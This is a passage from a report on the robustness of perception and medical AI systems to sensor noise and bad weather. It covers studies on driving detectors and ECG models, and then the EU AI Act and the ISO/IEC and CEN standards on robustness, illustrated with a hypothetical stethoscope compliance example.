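The order matters. When Zhang and colleagues trained the standard detector with random removals but without the new parts, its clean score fell from 66.9 to 56.1, and it scored only 12.1 without lidar. The full method scored 32.8 without lidar. That is probably close to the most these cameras can contribute, since the camera-only detector from the first phase scored 32.6.

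Training on one sensor fault did not protect against the other. When Zhang and colleagues removed only camera images in the later phases of training, the detector scored 5.2 without lidar. When they removed only lidar data, it scored 34.8 without cameras, far below the standard detector's 56.2. Engineers therefore have to train on each failure they expect.

### Radar and real weather

Radar gets through fog and snow much better than lidar's laser light does, so some engineers use both. The K-Radar dataset contains recordings of real drives from cameras, lidar and 4D radar, which measures height and speed as well as distance and direction. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, trained detectors on K-Radar data from normal weather, rain and sleet, then tested them on weather not in the training data.

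Their own method, DCDA, uses the radar data to repair the detector's internal lidar features. Two frozen networks guide the repair during training. One is a detector trained only in normal weather, which should detect the right objects from the repaired features. The other is trained to distinguish normal weather from bad, and should classify the repaired features as normal. Compared with L4DR, an earlier lidar and radar detector, DCDA raised average precision from 36.7 to 41.9 in fog, from 29.6 to 35.1 in light snow and from 21.9 to 26.3 in heavy snow.

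These are gains of about five points on real weather that was missing from training, which is more than most methods in this field have achieved. But DCDA did slightly worse than L4DR in rain, which both had trained on, and its score in heavy snow was only about half its 49.9 in normal weather. Comparisons between kinds of weather are rough because the roads and traffic also differ. On a simpler score that ignores height, L4DR did better in fog (81.3) than in normal weather (68.3), presumably because the foggy drives were easier.

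Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, found that adding a camera to two detectors that use lidar and radar improved them in normal weather, but helped little or even made them worse in bad weather. One reason is snow or rain on the lens. In the K-Radar dataset, 28 of the 58 drives have partly covered camera images, and 9 have images in which no object is visible.

Park and colleagues trained a network to estimate the reliability $R$ of each part of the image, from 0 to 1, and to multiply the camera features there by $0.2+0.8R$. A part behind a patch of snow then keeps a fifth of its influence, and a clear part keeps all of it. They labelled only whole images as clear or covered, and trained the network to learn how well the camera's features agree with those from lidar and radar in each case. Average precision was up to 7.4 points higher than with the detectors without a camera.

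Published figures for driving are hard to compare across studies. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports that its smaller model averaged 63.1 under the corruptions of nuScenes-C, a standard benchmark, or about 90% of its clean score. *MambaFusion* (2026) lists five camera and lidar detectors scoring between 52.7 and 67.1 in that benchmark's snow. Zhang and colleagues also used nuScenes-C snow, yet BEVFusion-MIT averaged only 28.8 over their five severities. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) explains that studies differ in how they produce corruptions, which severities they use, which trained copy of a model they test and how they score it. A buyer can therefore compare detectors reliably only within one study.

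### Medicine: heart recordings from portable devices

Hospitals have more control over recording conditions than carmakers have over the weather, but they lose it when patients record themselves at home. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, which also pick up power-line hum, the activity of other muscles and noise from their own movement. One smartwatch screening study excluded 22% of its participants because their signals were too poor.

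In *Detection of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from single-lead electrocardiography*, Khunte, Sangha and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to identify people whose hearts pump too weakly. Doctors normally diagnose this with an ultrasound scan. The researchers had 385,601 hospital ECGs, each paired with an ultrasound from about the same time, but no comparable collection from portable devices. They therefore kept only the signal from each hospital ECG that portable devices usually record and added artificial noise to it.

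Their noise model is Gaussian noise filtered into four frequency bands:

- 3–12 Hz, for tremor
- 12–50 Hz, for slower muscle activity
- 50–100 Hz, for electrode movement and power-line hum
- 100–150 Hz, for faster muscle activity and the overtones of the hum

Each time an ECG came up in training, the researchers picked one band, took a random ten-second stretch of its noise and added it to the ECG at a signal-to-noise ratio between 0.5 and 1.25. At a ratio of 0.5, the noise is twice as strong as the signal.

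For the test, they added recordings of real noise that they had not used in training. Three of the recordings came from a public database, and they extracted a fourth from an ECG made with a KardiaMobile, a portable device. The table gives results at a ratio of 0.5. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. False alarms are the percentage of people without the condition whom the model flags, at a threshold chosen on clean recordings.

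| Added noise | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, noise-trained | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 31.2 | 32.4 |
| Portable device | 0.72 | 0.87 | 86.8 | 47.7 |
| Electrode movement | 0.79 | 0.86 | 92.1 | 60.5 |
| Muscle activity | 0.81 | 0.87 | 79.0 | 39.2 |
| Baseline wander | 0.80 | 0.88 | 84.2 | 36.6 |

Training with noise did not reduce performance on clean recordings, and it recovered most of the loss on noisy ones. The false alarm rate is less reassuring than the AUROC. With noise from the portable device, even the noise-trained model would send nearly half of people without the condition for a scan, compared with a third on clean recordings. A higher threshold for noisy recordings would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss more patients.

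The baseline wander result is the best sign that the training carries over to other noise. Baseline wander is a slow drift of the whole signal, and *A Paralleled Multi-Task Learning-Based Framework for Single-Lead ECG Fine-Grained Noise Localization* puts it between 0.05 and 1 Hz, below the lowest training band. The test is weaker evidence about portable devices, because the device noise came from a single 30-second recording, and Khunte and colleagues added it to hospital ECGs instead of testing on ECGs from the device.

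*Practical intelligent diagnostic algorithm for wearable 12-lead ECG via self-supervised learning* sorted its test recordings by quality. Training on altered copies of recordings improved the detection score by 7.1% on 1,791 poor recordings, many with severe movement noise, and by 4.9% on 5,209 good ones. *Assessing the Impact of Downsampled ECGs and Alternative Loss Functions* found no significant benefit from adding random noise and baseline wander in training. This fits Khunte and colleagues' finding that noise training made no difference on clean recordings.

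A follow-up from Yale, *Development and multinational validation of an ensemble deep learning algorithm* (2025), used the same kind of noise training for a wider range of heart disease. AUROC was 0.88 at the original hospital, between 0.85 and 0.89 at four others, and 0.86 in a Brazilian population study. The test ECGs were ordinary clinical recordings, so these figures show that the model works for other hospitals and patients but are little evidence of how it handles other noise.

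Noise can differ between hospitals too. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* describes a model that sorts pacemaker alerts into true rhythm disorders and false signals such as noise. Versions trained on data from different groups of hospitals all recognised the rhythm disorders well but varied in how well they recognised noise, probably because each hospital supplied too few examples to cover the kinds of noise found elsewhere.

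### Which steps the fields share

In each field, a complete recipe has the same five steps:

1. Survey the noise that the system will receive, and how much harm each kind does. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, baseline wander lowered a combined accuracy score by less than 0.04, while movement lowered it by 0.1 to 0.2.
2. Model the noise, so that a computer can add it to clean examples at any strength.
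3. Train on a random mixture of kinds and strengths.
4. Test at several severities, with combinations of noises and with real recordings that played no part in training.
5. Monitor the system in use, and return to the first step when new noise appears.

The studies above stop at testing, but Tesla's driver assistance system shows how monitoring can fail. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also added software to detect degraded vision, but the software failed or warned too late in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed. Tesla told the regulator that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may have been more than were recorded. The investigation has grown from 2.4 million to 3.2 million cars (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

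Most of the work within these steps has to start afresh in each field:

| | Speech | Driving | Heart recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise recordings | Noise alone, usable with any speech | Whole drives, with all sensors running | Electrodes placed so that no heartbeat shows |
| Physical model | Speech plus echoes plus noise | Linked effects on camera, lidar and radar | Heartbeat plus noise in known frequency bands |
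| Severity | Decibels | Five levels, or the type of weather | Signal-to-noise ratio |
| Costly errors | A wrong word that reads well | A missed vehicle or pedestrian | A missed patient, or a needless scan |

How much error is tolerable can differ even within a field. A wrong word in a dictated shopping list may not matter much, but one in a dictated prescription could harm a patient.

### Why the speech recipe is mature

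Speech recognition's main advantage is that sound waves from different sources add together at the microphone, so a computer can mix a voice with the noise of a passing bus almost exactly as the air would. Engineers can record the bus once and reuse the recording with any voice in any language, and the voice's original transcript stays correct. The mixture is not perfect, because people raise their voices in noise and a recording from a quiet room does not include that.

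Bad weather is not additive in this way. To simulate fog, Zhang and colleagues had to change the camera image and remove lidar points according to their distance. For snow, they also had to insert false points. Each step is an approximation that another team may make differently, which helps explain why the scores for snow disagree so much.

Speech researchers have also shared noise collections, a physical scale for noise and public tests for more than 25 years. As recognisers improved, the tests moved from artificial mixtures to real recordings. A team can therefore find out fairly easily whether its simulated noise prepares a recogniser for a real café.

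Heart recordings have the same physical advantage, since electrical signals on the skin also add up, and Khunte and colleagues' method is close to multi-condition training. They lacked a large public set of portable-device recordings with confirmed diagnoses. Such a set would probably help more than a refined noise model, because it would show directly which noises the current model leaves out.

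## What standards and law ask for

In the European Union (EU), makers of some AI systems will soon have a legal duty to make them robust. So far, neither the law nor the main standards on robustness specify which noises a system must withstand or how much accuracy it may lose.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its requirements on high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. The rest have uses that the Act lists as high-risk, for example in education, employment or law enforcement.

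Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Its fourth paragraph, which comes closest to covering input noise, requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that come from their surroundings. Makers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, which can include backup systems. A second sensor or a procedure for handing bad inputs to a person might therefore help a maker comply.

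As Tamponi and colleagues point out, the article contains no parameters, metrics or acceptable limits. Its second paragraph only requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage other organisations to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. Without a limit, "as resilient as possible" is hard to apply, because one more sensor or another month of recordings would almost always make a system slightly more resilient.

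Article 13 may be more useful to a buyer. It requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness that the maker has tested and that users can expect, and any known circumstances that could lower it. The maker can choose how to measure robustness.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the European Commission had proposed in November 2025, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. One reason was that the standards were late, and makers would need them to comply.

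Some products will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a maker has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A clinic could therefore buy a newly made device in 2029 that has never had to comply with Article 15.

The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle laws, which are to incorporate corresponding requirements later, so Article 15 does not apply directly to a car's traffic-sign reader. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements for it that apply by 2 August 2028.

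### The overview and the standard on formal methods

The most detailed standards on the subject are international. The standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing a voluntary series, numbered 24029, on the robustness of neural networks.

Part 1, by ISO/IEC (2021), is a technical report that describes existing methods and imposes no requirements. It sorts them into three groups:

- Statistical methods measure performance on test data, then measure it again under changed conditions. A curve of word error rate against noise level is an example.
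- Formal methods are mathematical proofs, such as those that verification tools produce.
- Empirical methods rely on field trials, observation and expert judgement, as when engineers drive a test car through fog. Another team may not be able to reproduce the result, because it depends partly on opinion.

Each group covers only some aspects of robustness, so testers normally combine them. The report also describes a workflow in which testers state a goal, plan the tests, run them, analyse and interpret the results, and decide whether the system has met the goal. If it has not, they return to an earlier step and may change the goal or the metrics.

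The quality of the result therefore depends on the goal, and the report's example of a well-defined goal is weak. The report rightly rejects "robust to inputs unlike the training data" as too vague, but its example keeps almost the same wording and adds only that the inputs come from the same domain, that they can be realistic or hypothetical, and that the metrics come from a list. The example doesn't specify the type of noise, its severity or how much performance loss is acceptable, so two testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

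Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods and does contain requirements. To prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs, engineers must first state a stability property, meaning a range of inputs over which the output has to stay the same. They can check whether the output stays within a given limit over that range, or look for the largest range over which it is stable.

The range belongs to a domain, which engineers describe by measurable attributes. For face detection, the standard's example is faces at least 40 pixels wide and high, typically with more than 70% of the face visible, and ideally seen from the same height. But the example doesn't cover lighting or blur, so a detector could still miss a face that fits the description in a dark corridor.

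Most proofs are also local. An engineer can prove that a network still recognises the car in one particular photograph when the photograph is rotated by up to 5 degrees, but the proof does not cover other photographs. Global properties, which hold for all possible inputs, are easier to state when each input value has a meaning, as in systems that help aircraft avoid collisions, than when the values are pixels, which have no meaning individually. The standard notes that formal methods can be hard to scale, and the networks in the verification competitions are indeed small.

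### The draft standard on statistical methods

Statistical methods work for networks of any size, so Part 3 will probably matter most for ordinary noise. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft in December 2025. According to ISO, voting on the draft has closed, but the standard is still under development. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Define the domain of use, meaning the inputs that the system is supposed to handle.
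2. List the noises it has to withstand, with their variability and intensity, and justify the list.
3. Choose a measure of robustness and set a threshold for it.
4. Collect or generate test data that represents the domain and the noises.
5. Test each noise separately, where possible, and then test meaningful combinations.
6. Once the system is in use, regularly collect new data and check it against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is high.

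Engineers can compile the list of noises by breaking a car's surroundings down into weather, lighting and road conditions. They can also trace failures in the field back to kinds of noise that nobody had foreseen. This second method is the only part of the procedure that deals with such noise, and it works only after the noise has caused a failure.

The draft offers three main measures. The first is the drop in performance between normal and noisy data. The second is the pass rate of targeted tests, such as swapping neighbouring letters in a text and checking whether the output changes. Like flip probability, this can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. The third is the probability of failure, as in statistical verification, with special methods for estimating it when failures are rare. Two further measures, based on how well a network separates its data and on the curvature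 of its output, are suitable only for comparing networks.

The draft makes one poor suggestion, to treat low entropy as a sign of robustness. As with Tent, a network can become more confident without being right. Engineers who follow this suggestion should at least check accuracy too.

The maker has to set a threshold for each of the three main measures before the assessment. The draft contains no threshold for any task. It refers makers to the task, the domain, the specific use and the "existing body of knowledge and applicable good practices". It does not identify those practices, and its bibliography lists no field-specific standards, only general ones and research papers on methods.

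Setting the threshold in advance still stops a maker from seeing the final result and then declaring it good enough. But a maker that doesn't set one at the start may do so during development, in light of the system's baseline performance. If an early version loses seven points under noise, the maker could choose a threshold of eight. It would have to justify the choice in its documentation, but the draft does not require anyone outside the company to agree.

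The German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 (2020) is an earlier example of guidance on process. It sets out what developers should do about both corruption and deliberate attack, from the first concept of an AI system to its retirement. Teams that follow this kind of guidance still have to decide for themselves how robust their system needs to be.

### The draft procedure applied to a stethoscope

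Suppose a company makes an electronic stethoscope for clinics, with an AI system that reports whether a child's breathing contains crackles, short popping sounds that can be a sign of pneumonia. If an outside body has to assess the device before sale, Article 15 will apply to it from August 2028.

The table lists the decisions that the draft would leave to the company, with one possible choice for each.

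| Step | Decision left to the company | Possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Patients and places | Children aged 1 to 5, in clinics |
| | Whether crying is part of the domain | No, the nurse waits |
| Noises | Which to include | Voices, a fan, rubbing on clothes, electronic hiss |
| | How strong | Up to the loudness of the breathing |
| Measure | Drop, pass rate or probability of failure | Drop in performance |
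| | Which errors count | Missed crackles |
| | Threshold | At most 5 percentage points |
| Data | Real or artificially noisy recordings | Noise added to quiet recordings |
| | How many | 200 with crackles |
| Tests | Which combinations | Voices with rubbing |
| Monitoring | How often, and who supplies the correct answers | Once a year, a lung specialist |

The company has to document and justify its main choices. But it could justify different choices just as easily, and several of them can change the verdict.

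The measure is one of these. Say the system detects crackles in 184 of the 200 quiet recordings, or 92%. With voices added, it misses 14 of those and detects 6 it had missed, for a total of 176, or 88%. The stethoscope passes because the drop is only four points. A targeted test would instead count how often the voices change the answer. They change it in 20 of the 200 recordings, or 10%, so with a limit of 5% the stethoscope fails. The draft describes targeted tests as especially useful for noise within the intended domain, such as voices in a clinic, but leaves the choice open.

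The sample is also too small to support the verdict. With these numbers, the 95% confidence interval for the true drop is about zero to eight points. The draft compares the measured drop with the threshold but sets no minimum sample size, so a company could pass with 200 recordings and fail with 2,000, or the reverse.

Measuring robustness by the drop in performance can favour a worse device, as relative mCE can. A rival stethoscope that detects crackles in 70% of quiet recordings and 67% of noisy ones loses only three points, although it misses nearly three times as many crackles in noise as the first device. The separate duty on accuracy should exclude the rival, but Article 15 sets no limit for accuracy either.

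The chosen measure also would not reveal false alarms. The system may mistake the rubbing of cloth for crackles and report them in healthy children, who might then get antibiotics they do not need. To detect these errors, the company would also have to test recordings without crackles.

The most important decision may be whether to include crying in the domain. Small children often cry when a stranger examines them, and a company that excludes crying never has to show that its system works in those conditions. The draft allows robustness to come from organisational measures, such as warning the nurse to wait. A company that relies on such a warning should test how reliably the device detects crying. Children who never calm down would still go without a result, and no robustness score would include them.

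The company has similar discretion over combinations of noises. Four noises can combine in 11 ways (six pairs, four groups of three, and all four at once), and the company has judged only one of them meaningful, although a clinic with a fan running and parents talking is just as plausible.

After release, the company also has to get correct answers for recordings from real clinics. These recordings usually have no quiet version, so the company would have to compare recordings from noisy rooms with others from quiet rooms, where the children may also differ. The AI Act requires makers to have a plan for monitoring their systems after sale, and the 2026 amendments require the Commission to publish guidance and a voluntary template for such plans by September 2027. The guidance and template could settle some of the practical questions but are unlikely to settle the medical ones.

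### The European standard on robustness

If a maker follows a harmonised standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Makers may comply with EU law in other ways, but then they have to show that the product meets the requirements. Following an ISO/IEC standard does not by itself show this.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that they missed the first deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2026 they published one harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The others are still in development.

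The place of robustness in these plans has changed. The European bodies adopted Part 1 of the ISO/IEC series as a technical report in December 2023, but it contains only an overview. They planned to set the requirements in EN 18229, a standard on the trustworthiness of AI. An early data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's portal for standards, lists two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and one on accuracy and robustness. Work on the second part began in May 2025, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project record from the German standards body DIN.

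By July 2026 the first part had been split into three. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists separate parts on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy or robustness. New projects for Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness, began on 4 August 2026. The DIN record for Part 5 shows no draft.

Anyone who looks up the old number may be misled. DIN lists a draft of EN 18229-2 for January 2027 titled "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary describes a transparency standard. The draft is probably the transparency part, listed under its former title.

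High-risk duties first apply sixteen months after the start of the robustness project. The quality management standard appeared almost three and a half years after the Commission's request. At that pace, Part 5 would appear around the beginning of 2030. Work on the earlier combined part should speed up Part 5, but makers of high-risk systems may well have to start complying without it. The Commission can fill the gap with guidelines or common specifications, which are technical rules it adopts itself.

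### General or field-specific standards

Part 5 will probably apply to all sectors. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part, which began on the same day, as not specific to any sector. Tamponi and colleagues argue that a general standard cannot specify robustness, because the relevant kinds of noise, tests and limits depend on the use, the data and the type of model. Such a standard would leave so much to interpretation that makers could formally comply without learning much about their systems.

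They propose layered standards instead. General standards would define shared terms and principles. Standards for each field would list the input changes that matter there, along with their causes and remedies at each stage of a system's life. The European standards bodies would also maintain an evolving repository of tests, metrics, thresholds and benchmarks. Makers could contribute methods and experience, and the entries would inform practice until the next official update.

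The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, prefers a few general requirements, with sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues, who cite this preference from *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), note that the centre also expects the general requirements to be prescriptive and clear enough to guide makers in choosing tests. They consider it hardly feasible for requirements to be that general and still give such guidance.

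Their main example doesn't fully support their conclusion. They compare two systems that look for disease in medical images and were tested in completely different ways. The kidney cancer system was tested against six kinds of deliberate attack. The tuberculosis system was trained on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested on X-rays from the United States. But the kidney cancer system was also trained on images from one source and tested on images from another, and somebody could attack the tuberculosis system too. The difference in testing may reflect what each team wanted to study as much as which tests each system needs.

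The stethoscope example supports their argument better. No general standard could specify how loudly parents talk in a clinic or how many missed cases of pneumonia are tolerable, but paediatricians could at least agree on typical values. The same is true of road noise in a speech recogniser or dirt on a traffic sign.

However, a standard for all sectors could settle more than the current draft does. It could require a minimum sample or a confidence interval. It could also require makers to report accuracy under noise as well as the drop in accuracy, count every type of error, and set the threshold before seeing how the system performs. None of these requirements depends on the field, and together they would remove several of the stethoscope company's easiest ways to pass. A general standard could therefore meet both of the Joint Research Centre's demands for the procedure, but not for the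 list of noises or the limits.

A further, practical argument for the centre's position is that the standards bodies have needed years to produce one general standard, and a separate one for every field would take far longer. In the meantime, a general standard covers products for which no field committee exists. Detailed lists are also risky because makers would train on exactly the noises listed, as researchers have done with ImageNet-C. A field standard would need some test noises that the assessor chooses and the maker does not know in advance.

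The repository would show where to find the "applicable good practices" mentioned in the ISO/IEC draft. But makers would have a reason to propose tests that their own products pass, so somebody independent would have to review the entries. Makers also have little reason to publish failures. Keeping a repository current is difficult too. Tamponi and colleagues describe the OECD's existing catalogue of tools and metrics as out of date. Entries would carry no presumption of compliance, since only harmonised standards do.

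The EU is already moving towards layered standards, with specific ones built on general ones. The Commission's original request to the standards bodies allowed specifications for particular fields, and called for at least a range of technical options where one rule could not fit every purpose. The committee writing EN 18229 is also preparing a standard on evaluating computer vision, and an international one on language systems is in development. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission is to request further documents that combine the general AI standards with those for regulated products such as medical devices. These documents can hardly be finished before the general standards they build on.

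Layers of standards alone would not protect a system against noise that no committee has listed. A shared repository of failures could help more. If one company finds that the hum of a new type of hospital bed makes its stethoscope wrongly report crackles, other makers could learn of the problem from the repository before their devices fail in the same way. That would depend on companies being willing, or obliged, to report their failures.
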